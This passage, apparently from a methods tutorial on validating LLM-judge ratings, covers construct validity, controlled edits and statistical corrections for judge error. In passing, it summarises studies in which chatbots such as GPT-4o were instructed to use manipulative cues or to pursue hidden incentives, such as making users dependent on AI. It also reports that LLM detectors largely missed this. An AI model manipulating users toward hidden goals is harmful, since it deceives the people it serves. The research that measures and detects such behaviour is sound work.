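The Mill Street judge could give the same ratings every time, and agree with human coders about as often as they agree with each other, but still be measuring something other than scepticism. If most of the sceptical lines at the meeting were also gloomy, a judge that passed every gloomy line would do well on both tests. At a meeting where the plan's supporters complained about how noisy and dirty the street is, the same judge would wrongly rate their complaints as sceptical.

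### Validity as an argument

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of construct validity to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 paper on psychological tests. In 1989, Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself.

On Messick's account, "the judge is valid" is incomplete without saying which interpretation of the ratings is meant. The Mill Street ratings could be good evidence of how sceptical a speaker sounded but poor evidence of what the speaker privately believes. The researcher has to state the interpretation, work out what else should be true if it is right, and check whether those things are true.

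Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary into machine learning in 2021. Jacobs is also one of the researchers behind the survey of LLM measurement in the first section, where Desai and colleagues list six kinds of evidence. For the Mill Street study, they could look like this:

| Kind of evidence | Question | A check at Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the ratings look plausible? | Read a random sample of lines that passed and failed |
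| Content | Do they cover the whole construct? | See whether doubts about shops and buses pass, as well as doubts about traffic |
| Convergent | Do they match other measures of the same construct? | Compare them with human coders' labels |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from measures of related constructs? | See whether rude or gloomy supporters score low |
| Predictive | Do they go with outcomes outside the text? | See whether high scorers later vote against the closure |
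| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory says they should? | Compare speakers with and without the sceptical instruction |

A judge can do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another. Even if Akbulut and colleagues' judge found all eight manipulative cues on its list, its ratings would not fully cover manipulation, because the list leaves out misleading statistics.

### What published studies check

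Desai and colleagues surveyed 50 measurement tasks and found no reported validation for 8 of them. For 38 tasks (39 by another count in the survey), researchers provided convergent evidence by comparing the LLM's output with another measure of the same concept. Every other kind of evidence was much rarer. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence.

Some researchers validated only some of their ratings. Sultan and colleagues, for example, had an LLM label headlines for four concepts but checked only the labels for the concept most central to their question.

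The comparisons varied in quality too. In 30 tasks the other measure came from people, and in 16 it came from other software (some tasks used both). Eight tasks took their reference labels from a ready-made tool such as the LIWC word-count dictionary, and in six of these the researchers hadn't checked that the tool worked for their purpose. If the Mill Street researcher took the reference labels from a dictionary, an LLM judge's correct rating of the line about the shopkeepers would be counted as an error.

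Checking a small sample can also miss a failure. In one study, researchers checked 50 of 68,000 posts. If 1% of posts belong to some category, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, in which case the check can't show whether the LLM can find that category.

Desai and colleagues warn that relying only on agreement with an older measure can carry that measure's mistakes into the new one. The other kinds of evidence matter because they don't all depend on the same reference labels.

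### Known groups

A known-groups test compares ratings between groups of speakers who should differ. For example, if half the speakers in a meeting get an instruction to be sceptical, the judge should rate more of their lines as sceptical than of the other speakers' lines.

Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses with the instruction to use them and 8.8% without it. This gap is evidence that the ratings track the intended construct, because a judge that labelled responses at random, or always gave the same label, wouldn't produce it.

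The result is less informative about manipulation in general. The chatbot had instructions to use particular cues and the judge looked for those cues, so you would expect a large gap even if the list left out important forms of manipulation. The comparison also lacked an ordinary chatbot. People in the control group read information cards instead of chatting, so the judge had nothing to rate. Adding a chatbot that discussed the same policies without a hidden goal would have shown how often the judge finds cues in normal conversation.

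The researchers ran experiments on public policy, finance and health, but used the judge only on the policy conversations because they had not validated it on the other two topics.

#### The right direction but the wrong size

A judge can pass a known-groups test and still miss most of the difference between the groups. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on AI, and in the other two it had none.

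To check that the model had followed its instructions, an LLM judge and human raters scored a small sample of conversations from 1 to 5:

| | Average with a hidden incentive or personalisation | Average without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a hidden incentive, human raters | 4.54 | 1.42 | 3.12 |
| Pursuit of a hidden incentive, LLM judge | 2.17 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Personalisation, human raters | 3.83 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
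| Personalisation, LLM judge | 3.50 | 2.83 | 0.67 |

The judge's averages differ in the right direction, but by only about a third as much as the human raters' averages. The human raters thought the model was plainly pursuing its hidden incentive, but the judge's average for the same conditions was below the midpoint of the scale. A researcher who counted only scores of 3 or more would probably have missed many of these conversations.

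The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. The judge's scores are too low, but the correlation doesn't show this, as with the strict essay judges in the previous section.

#### When the judge finds no difference

If the judge passes as many lines from ordinary speakers as from speakers instructed to be sceptical, either the judge can't detect scepticism or the instructed speakers didn't express it. The ratings alone can't show which is true.

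In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) set up an introverted chatbot and an extroverted one to answer questions about Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach". A Gemini model then labelled each answer "Introvert" or "Extrovert". It labelled most of the answers from both chatbots "Introvert", and it used "Extrovert" only slightly more often for the extroverted chatbot.

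Some details suggest that the language model was a bad judge. The judge mostly disregarded the extroverted chatbot's longer answers and emojis. The judge's explanations often cited "detailed explanation" and "prefers written" as signs of introversion, but both chatbots were explaining a poem in writing, so neither sign could distinguish them.

Other details suggest the chatbots may not have differed much. The personality instruction was only a couple of words at the end of the prompt, and both prompts asked for a "friendly" expert with a conversational tone. Explaining a poem gives an extrovert few chances to be outgoing. The linguistic experts who read the answers thought most conversations showed the intended personality, but they found no sign of personality in some of the published examples.

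Jayakumar and colleagues also tried a classifier that other researchers had trained to detect personality. Like the judge, it rated both chatbots as introverted, and it scored the one meant to be extroverted as slightly less extroverted than the other. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments by 7,134 introverts and only 1,920 extroverts, which may have biased it towards introversion. It may therefore agree with the judge only because both have the same bias.

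The way to resolve the ambiguity is to have people rate a sample without knowing which speakers got the instruction:

| Do people find a difference? | Does the judge? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The instruction took effect and the judge detects at least part of it |
| Yes | No | The judge is missing the construct |
| No | No | The instruction had little effect, or the conversation gave no chance to show it |
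| No | Yes | The judge is responding to something else, such as longer lines |

Shen and colleagues' human ratings did this job. Without them, the judge's low scores could have meant that GPT-4o pursued its incentives only half-heartedly.

It also helps to include a few speakers with an exaggerated instruction, such as "object to everything about the closure". If the judge can't distinguish even these speakers from the rest, the problem is probably the judge.

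#### Why the instruction isn't the right answer

A researcher could calculate the judge's accuracy without human labels by treating the instruction as the truth. This shortcut assumes that every line from a speaker with the sceptical instruction is sceptical and that every other line is not.

Suppose speakers instructed to be sceptical say 100 lines, of which 40 are sceptical, and speakers without the instruction also say 100 lines, of which 10 are sceptical. A perfect judge passes those 50 sceptical lines. If it is scored on whether it passes lines from instructed speakers and fails the rest, it gets 40 of the first 100 right and 90 of the second, for an accuracy of 65%. If the instruction also makes speakers long-winded, a judge that passed every long line, sceptical or not, could score close to 100%. Revising the perfect judge's prompt to raise this accuracy would therefore make it worse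 at identifying sceptical lines.

The reasoning is also circular, because the researcher validates the ratings by assuming that the instruction took effect, which is what the researcher wants to use the ratings to show.

Chen and colleagues call a label "provenance-inherited" when it comes from how someone produced a text, not from reading it. They tested one dataset with such labels, in which each text's label depended on which side of a pair it was on. A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the right side in 99.6% of pairs. A judge could therefore get a near-perfect score on that dataset without being able to detect the construct.

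Comparing groups is a fair test if the researcher predicts only that one group will have a higher average rating. The test becomes circular if the researcher gives every line its group's label.

### Related constructs

An instruction to be sceptical may make the speaker ruder and more negative as well as more sceptical, and a judge that detects any of these changes will pass the known-groups test. The researcher therefore needs convergent evidence that the ratings correlate with other measures of scepticism, and discriminant evidence that they are not ratings of rudeness or negativity.

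Suppose people rate 60 speakers on all three qualities, and two judges rate the same speakers only for scepticism. The correlations might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Scepticism, rated by people | Rudeness, rated by people | Negativity, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scepticism, rated by people | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Scepticism, rated by judge A | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Scepticism, rated by judge B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

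Judge A's ratings correlate most strongly with scepticism. They also correlate with negativity (0.45), but this isn't a fault, because sceptical speakers tend to be negative about the plan. A test that required zero correlation with negativity would therefore penalise accurate ratings.

Judge B's correlation of 0.48 with scepticism might look acceptable in a study that reported nothing else. But its ratings go much more closely with negativity. If a judge measured only negativity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings of it, you would expect its correlation with scepticism to be

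$$0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

So judge B's apparent success could come entirely from the overlap between the two qualities.

A version of this test that takes less work uses lines that have one of the qualities but not another. "I'm grateful for all the work on this, but I don't think traffic will fall" is sceptical but polite. "Only an idiot would oppose this" is rude but supportive. "Mill Street is filthy, noisy and dangerous, so close it" is very negative, but about the street rather than the plan. For a judge that rates whether residents feel unsafe, Desai and colleagues suggest a similar check using complaints about a neighbourhood that have nothing to do with safety.

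#### The EU consultation study

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested an LLM's ratings of texts against what the writers said about themselves in a survey. When the European Commission consulted the public about regulating AI, some companies, public bodies and citizens both submitted a text and answered the survey, which provided 348 cases with two measures of the same respondent.

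A Qwen model rated each text five times, on a scale from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions. The five runs were almost identical, with intraclass correlations (a measure of how closely repeated scores match) of 0.994 to 0.996.

The correlations with the survey answers were much lower:

| LLM's rating of the text | Safety, from the survey | Rights, from the survey | Explainability, from the survey |
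|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The convergent evidence is weak, since the highest correlation between an LLM rating and the survey answer on the same topic is 0.18. The discriminant evidence is also poor. The LLM's rating for rights correlates almost as strongly with the survey answer about explainability as with the one about rights, so it may reflect a general tendency to raise concerns.

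Batzdorfer and Santagiustina attribute part of the gap to a difference in the questions. The model was asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents were asked how concerned they were about them. Almost everyone who mentions safety in a submission is concerned about it, so the ratings couldn't distinguish mild from strong concern.

They then prompted the model to predict the survey answers, giving it a description of each point on the scale and some worked examples. The correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16, so the new prompt didn't solve the problem. The texts may not contain the information needed to predict the answers.

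The gap between text and survey also depended on who was writing. Business associations expressed about one standard deviation more concern in their texts than their survey answers suggested, while public authorities expressed 0.7 standard deviations less. If random LLM errors were the only cause, the gaps would have averaged about zero in each group. One reason may be that public submissions are partly meant to make an impression on regulators, customers and rivals, although the study can't show what the writers intended.

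Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, since people's answers depend on how a survey words its questions. They conclude that the survey and the ratings measured different things. The ratings might reasonably measure how much concern a text expresses in public, but they can't stand in for the survey. Someone would have to read the submissions and compare them with the ratings to find out whether the ratings measure even the text well.

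The Mill Street researcher could easily create the same mismatch. Suppose the researcher validates the judge by asking speakers afterwards how sceptical they are of the plan. A speaker who privately loves the plan but played the sceptic well would score high with the judge and low on the questionnaire. That disagreement would be evidence against using the judge's score to measure belief, but not against using it to measure what the speaker said.

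### Predicting outcomes outside the text

A rating is more convincing if it predicts something that the judge had no access to, provided that the construct should predict it.

Akbulut and colleagues asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation, so they could check whether manipulative cues were associated with persuasion. On public policy, the chatbot persuaded more people than the information cards did, whether or not it was instructed to use the cues. They found no significant difference in persuasion between these two chatbot conditions, despite the large difference in cues.

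Results for individual cues were mixed. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or encouraged doubt about the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the difference, because a chatbot may appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

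Shen and colleagues found an even weaker relationship. They had GPT-4o rate all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and deception. Each conversation received nine scores, including truthfulness and fairness. Only the score for general persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.137.

Whether these results count against the judges depends on what the scores are claimed to show. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by how it works, so a judge should flag even an attempt that persuades nobody. Shen and colleagues likewise say that the detectors may be good at the task their designers had in mind. But both studies give evidence against reading a high manipulation score as a sign that a chatbot is changing people's minds.

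The conversations contain some information about belief change. When Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict each person's final belief, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. This isn't a fair comparison with the detectors, though, because the models also received the person's starting belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95, so the starting belief alone helps to predict the change.

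### Controlled edits

The tests so far compare texts that differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to change one thing in a line and check what happens to the rating. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that to call a measure valid is to claim that the property causes the score. If scepticism causes the rating, adding or removing scepticism should change the rating, and other edits shouldn't.

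This gives two measures. Let $x$ be a line, $x'$ an edited version of it, and $J$ the judge's label. Invariance is how often the label stays the same when the edit preserves the construct:

$$S = \Pr\left[J(x) = J(x')\right]$$

Construct sensitivity is how often the label changes when the edit changes the construct:

$$R = \Pr\left[J(x) \neq J(x')\right]$$

A researcher needs to measure both invariance and sensitivity, because a useless judge can get a perfect score on either one. A judge that always answers "no" has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and a judge that changes its label whenever the text changes has the reverse. Averaging the two scores gives both judges 0.5, which doesn't show how each one fails. Chen and colleagues say that research on judges has measured invariance thoroughly, but they know of none that measured sensitivity alongside it.

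#### How Chen and colleagues tested judges

One study used scientific claims rather than dialogue. Its construct was whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. For example, the claim that a method may improve performance "in this basin" is modest. Replacing that phrase with "in all basins" extends the claim to more cases, and replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves" makes a stronger commitment. The study also included edits that should not change the rating, such as reordering clauses and changing the formatting or level of formality.

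A model wrote the edits and a model from a different family screened them. Three people then read each pair, without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence supported. If a model had made this decision, the test would only have compared models with each other. Seven judges from other families then graded the sentences. The researchers turned the grades into labels by choosing a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or more.

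The judges almost always kept the same label when they should have (mean invariance 0.945), but they also kept it for about two thirds of the edits that changed the claim (mean construct sensitivity 0.319). Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Strengthening a quantity word, such as changing "some" to "all", changed the label 44.5% of the time, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21.0% of the time. All seven judges were more sensitive to edits that broadened a claim than to edits that made it more certain.

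All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so a stronger one may do better. The test would also count no change if a judge lowered its grade after an edit without crossing the boundary between two labels.

#### Edits that weren't neutral

Writing edits that preserved the claim was difficult. People confirmed only 96 of the 190 edits meant to preserve it, compared with 246 of the 288 meant to change it.

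The model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add the claim that something is well known. In the first batch, people judged that most of the padded sentences had changed the original claim. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't fix this, but a program that rejected such phrases did.

Even then, one of the three people thought that a more precise description changed what the sentence claimed, and the other two mostly disagreed. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that added length, so their invariance figure doesn't measure whether longer text affects the judges.

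The same care is necessary in dialogue, because adding "to be honest" to "I love this plan" can suggest that the speaker expected not to love it.

#### Matching edits for Mill Street

Unlike the test of definitions in the previous section, this one leaves the definition alone and changes the lines. Here are three edits that should preserve the label and three that should change it:

| Original line | Edited line | Correct label before and after |
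|---|---|---|
| "I doubt this will cut traffic. The cars will just move to Bridge Road." | "The cars will just move to Bridge Road. I doubt this will cut traffic." | Entailment, entailment |
| "I love this plan. We should start tomorrow." | "I love this plan. No doubt we should start tomorrow." | Contradiction, contradiction |
| "Is the next meeting at six or at seven?" | "Is the next damn meeting at six or at seven?" | Neutral, neutral |
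| "The shopkeepers doubt they'll keep their customers, but I think they're wrong." | "The shopkeepers doubt they'll keep their customers, and I think they're right." | Contradiction, entailment |
| "I doubt this will cut traffic. The cars will just move to Bridge Road." | "I doubt this will cause trouble. The cars will just move to Bridge Road." | Entailment, contradiction |
| "Oh, brilliant. The last road closure only gave us four years of traffic jams." | "Oh, brilliant. The last road closure gave us four years without traffic jams." | Entailment, contradiction |

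The "doubt" rule from the first section gave the correct total for the speaker but does badly on these edits. Its label changes for "No doubt we should start tomorrow", so its invariance is 2/3. Its label doesn't change for any of the last three edits, so its construct sensitivity is 0.

The same edit can matter for one construct and not for another. Adding "damn" to a line shouldn't affect a rating of scepticism, but it should affect a rating of rudeness. The researcher can therefore use the same pair of lines to test whether one judge's rating stays the same and another's changes.

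The edits also have to fit the study's scoring rule. Changing "I love this plan" to "They love this plan" might turn a contradiction into a neutral line. That should change a fail to a pass only if the study counts every line that doesn't contradict the instruction as a pass.

People who don't know the purpose of each edit should label both the original and edited lines, and the researcher should drop pairs on which they disagree. The judge then rates each version separately, in the same context. It is better to count a change only if in the right direction, because a judge that labels the shopkeeper's line neutral after the edit has changed its label but is still wrong. Rerunning the judge on the unedited lines shows how many changes to expect by chance.

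A real test would need more than six pairs. Even with 50 pairs, if a judge changes its label correctly in 65% of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 78%. Several edits of the same line aren't independent, so it is better to edit many lines once than a few lines many times. Reporting results by type of edit could show, for example, that a judge handles negation well but fails on reported speech.

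### Can surface features produce the same labels?

A judge may agree with people on a validation set because the set is easy to label without detecting the construct. Chen and colleagues tested this on public datasets that researchers use to evaluate judges and similar models. They trained simple programs that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words. Given two answers to the same question, the programs had to pick the one that the dataset marked as better:

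| Dataset | Correct choices from surface features alone |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

RM-Bench did best, probably because its designers deliberately varied the style of the answers. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This length problem is in an unexpected direction. A fifth dataset had no pairs to compare.

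GPT-4's agreement of more than 80% with human choices, mentioned in the first section, also comes from MT-Bench. The surface programs' 67.4% comes from a different selection of pairs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a judge's agreement looks less impressive next to 67% than next to 50%. The human votes aren't necessarily wrong, since people may really prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the votes reflect quality or length.

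They propose measuring how much room a dataset leaves for a judge to prove itself:

$$\text{Validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

Here $a_{\text{human}}$ is how well people agree with the labels and $a_{\text{surface}}$ is how well the best surface program agrees with them, both corrected for chance. Suppose that on the Mill Street lines a second human coder reaches a kappa of 0.70, the judge reaches 0.65, and a program that uses only the length and punctuation of each line reaches 0.60. The validation power is only 0.10, and most of the judge's agreement could come from the same surface features, even though 0.65 would look good on its own.

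In that case the researcher should change the validation set before changing the judge. They could add short sceptical lines, such as "It won't work," and long supportive ones, until the surface program does little better than chance. If the judge still reaches 0.65 on the new set, length and punctuation can no longer explain its score.

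## How do rating errors change a study's conclusions?

Even a judge that does well on all of these tests will mislabel some lines, and rating more lines doesn't make the mistakes average out. Suppose the Mill Street researcher's judge has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.80 and a true-negative rate (TNR) of 0.95. It passes 80% of the sceptical lines and correctly fails 95% of the others. If a share $p$ of all lines are truly sceptical, the share that the judge passes is, on average,

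$$\text{observed} = \text{TPR}\times p + (1-\text{TNR})\times(1-p)$$

The first term covers the sceptical lines that the judge catches, and the second covers the other lines that it passes by mistake.

Now suppose the researcher studies many meetings, and that 30% of the lines from instructed speakers are sceptical, compared with 10% from everyone else:

| Speakers | Truly sceptical | Correctly passed | Wrongly passed | Observed rate |
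|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 30% | 24% | 3.5% | 27.5% |
| Without it | 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Difference | 20 points | | | 15 points |

The instruction raised scepticism by 20 percentage points, but the ratings show a rise of only 15. The gap shrinks because the judge misses some sceptical lines, which lowers the higher rate, and wrongly marks other lines as sceptical, which raises the lower rate. If 20% of the lines were actually sceptical, the two kinds of error would cancel, and the measured rate would be correct even though the judge mislabelled 8% of the lines.

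If the error rates are the same in both groups, rating errors multiply every difference between the groups by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.75 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that rates at random.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for $p$ gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

For the instructed speakers, this is (0.275 − 0.05)/0.75, or 30%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

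The researcher has to estimate the two error rates from human-labelled lines, and small mistakes in them matter a lot when the construct is rare. If only 2% of lines are manipulative, this judge labels 6.5% of all lines as manipulative, and three quarters of those are false alarms. A researcher who estimated the TNR as 0.93 when it was actually 0.95 would get an impossible corrected rate of −0.7%.

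A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee and colleagues start from this standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

Here $o$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of lines that only the judge rated, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled lines without and with the construct. With 2,000 judge-rated lines and 200 human-labelled ones, 60 of them sceptical, the 95% interval around 30% is about ±5.9 points. Even with unlimited judge-rated lines, it would only narrow to ±5.3 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

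In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals calculated from raw judge ratings almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### When errors differ between conditions

Suppose the instruction makes speakers gloomier but no more sceptical, so the true rate is 10% in both groups. If the judge mistakes some of the gloom for scepticism, its TNR might fall to 0.85 for instructed speakers. The observed rates are

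$$0.80\times0.10 + 0.15\times0.90 = 21.5\%$$

for instructed speakers and 12.5% for the others. The judge has created the whole 9-point difference. With 500 independent lines in each group, an ordinary significance test would treat it as strong evidence of an effect, and more lines would make the false result look even more certain.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that differences in error rates between groups can also reverse a real effect. If 20% of instructed speakers' lines and 10% of uninstructed speakers' lines are sceptical, but the lower TNR applies to the uninstructed group, the observed rates are 20% for instructed speakers and 21.5% for uninstructed speakers.

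#### Why pooled validation isn't enough

The researcher might validate the judge on a mixture of lines from both groups and find an average TNR of 0.90. In the example where the instruction has no effect, correcting both groups with that average gives estimated rates of 16.4% and 3.6%. The false difference grows from 9 points to almost 13, because the correction divides it by J but ignores the difference in TNR that caused it. Using each group's own TNR gives 10% for both.

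Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in real data. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its F1 score was high, at 0.916 on a sample of 288 replies, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (1 of 38 replies) to 33.3% under another (7 of 21). These counts are too small to be sure that the rates differ.

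A second check, on 300 matched cases, is more convincing. By the scorer's ratings, telling a model, in effect, "I'm confident you know this" produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral follow-up. The difference was only 2.3 points under labels from a separate LLM, and its interval included zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both methods. Because the reference labels came from an LLM and not from people, the study shows that the two automatic methods disagree about the effect, but not which one is right.

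Sharing error rates between speakers can do even more damage. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two models answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but ratings by Mistral Large gave a different picture:

| Method | Estimated advantage for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
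| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident but wrong conclusion, but left an interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each model and the difference between them, and to weaken their claims when J is low. A shared correction can still mislead when the J values are similar. On mathematics questions, the models were almost tied and the difference in J wasn't statistically clear, yet the shared correction favoured Qwen by 8.9 points.

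#### Choosing the lines to check

The validation sample should include lines from every condition, both those the judge passed and those it failed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used an LLM to identify remote jobs in LinkedIn postings and then compared their pay with that of other jobs. The LLM's positive labels passed a precision check, but it tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. This made the pay gap look nearly 40% smaller than it was, and a larger dataset would not have fixed this. Checking a sample from both labelled groups corrected the estimate. The same thing could happen at Mill Street if the most persuasive speakers were subtle sceptics whom the judge missed.

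A sample of difficult lines is useful for finding mistakes, but it makes them look more common than they are. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's positive labels for the neutral prompt were right in a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

### Combining judge ratings with human labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the judge's two error rates and works backwards from them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes a shorter route. It uses a random sample of human-labelled lines to measure how far the judge's average is from the human one, then adds that gap to the judge's average for the remaining lines:

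$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{\hat y}_{\text{rest}} + \left(\bar y_{\text{human}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the judge's label, $y$ is the human label, and a bar marks an average. The average marked "rest" covers the lines that only the judge labelled, and the other two cover the lines that both the judge and people labelled.

Suppose the judge passes 27.5% of 2,000 lines. On another 200 lines, chosen at random, people pass 62 (31%) and the judge passes 57 (28.5%). The judge's pass rate is 2.5 points too low on these 200 lines, so adding 2.5 points to the original 27.5% gives a corrected estimate of 30%.

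A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones. In this example it is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 30.3%. If the judge's labels were unrelated to the human ones, the best value would be near zero.

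Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For this judge, a true rate of 30% and the same numbers of lines, their formulas give these 95% margins:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.9 points |
| PPI | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

The judge's raw ratings would give an estimate of 27.5% with a margin of only ±2.0 points, but that interval, from 25.5% to 29.5%, would miss the true rate of 30%.

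PPI++ also did better than the other corrections in Fiedler's biology comparison. It correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it overestimated the advantage. Its estimate was 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, which excludes the true value of 4.8.

#### What the methods assume

PPI requires the human-labelled lines to be a random sample from the same population as the rest. If the researcher instead picks lines so that half are sceptical, the judge labels 42.5% of them sceptical and people label 50%, a gap of 7.5 points. Adding this gap to the judge's overall rate of 27.5% gives 35%, although the true rate is 30%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 30%, because it depends only on the judge's error rates on sceptical and non-sceptical lines, not on how many of each are in the sample. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It assumes, however, that these error rates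 are the same in the sample as in the study.

Design-based supervised learning lets researchers choose some kinds of line more often than others, provided that they record the chances. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method. In a simplified form, it gives each line a corrected value:

$$\tilde y_i = \hat y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(y_i - \hat y_i\right)$$

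Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the line and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the researcher would select it for labelling. A line that nobody labelled keeps the judge's label. Suppose people label one in ten of the lines that the judge failed. If they label one of these lines sceptical, its corrected value is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, because it also represents nine unlabelled lines. The value means nothing for that line alone, but the researcher can average these values or use them as the outcome in a regression.

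Baumann and colleagues explain that this method works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as every line has a known chance of being selected for checking and that chance isn't close to zero. A researcher who checks only the lines the judge passed can't use the method to recover the lines the judge missed.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested both methods on four datasets and found that they usually came closer to the results from full expert labelling than a small expert-labelled sample did alone. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but its performance varied more between datasets. Desai and colleagues, however, describe the gains from such methods as usually small. If the judge provides probabilities, keeping them can also help, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that reducing them to a single label affected the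 precision of the final estimate.

#### How many human labels a judge can save

Ratings still need the correction when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies with no real difference between conditions. A sound test should give a false positive in 5% of these studies, but tests on the raw labels from a biased yes/no judge with a kappa of 0.81 did so in about 37%. On graded scales, the risk of a false positive was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one condition can produce a significant result.

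Agreement does determine how much work the judge saves. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, the human labels are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

labels, where $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of lines with human labels and $N$ is the total. In the Mill Street example $\rho^2$ is 0.59, so 200 human labels and the judge together are as precise as about 430 human labels. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels per condition. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. As with any validation, the researcher should tune the prompt on other lines.

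Some studies are better off without the judge. Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan-Gladen correction, with unlimited judge ratings, is more precise than averaging the same number of human labels. If the judge is equally accurate on lines that reflect the instruction and lines that don't, it must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on people's choices between chatbot answers met their condition, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

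#### What to report

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for reporting estimates based on judges. For a dialogue study, the main items are:

- the raw and corrected rates, and the correction method
- the judge's TPR and TNR in each condition, with confidence intervals
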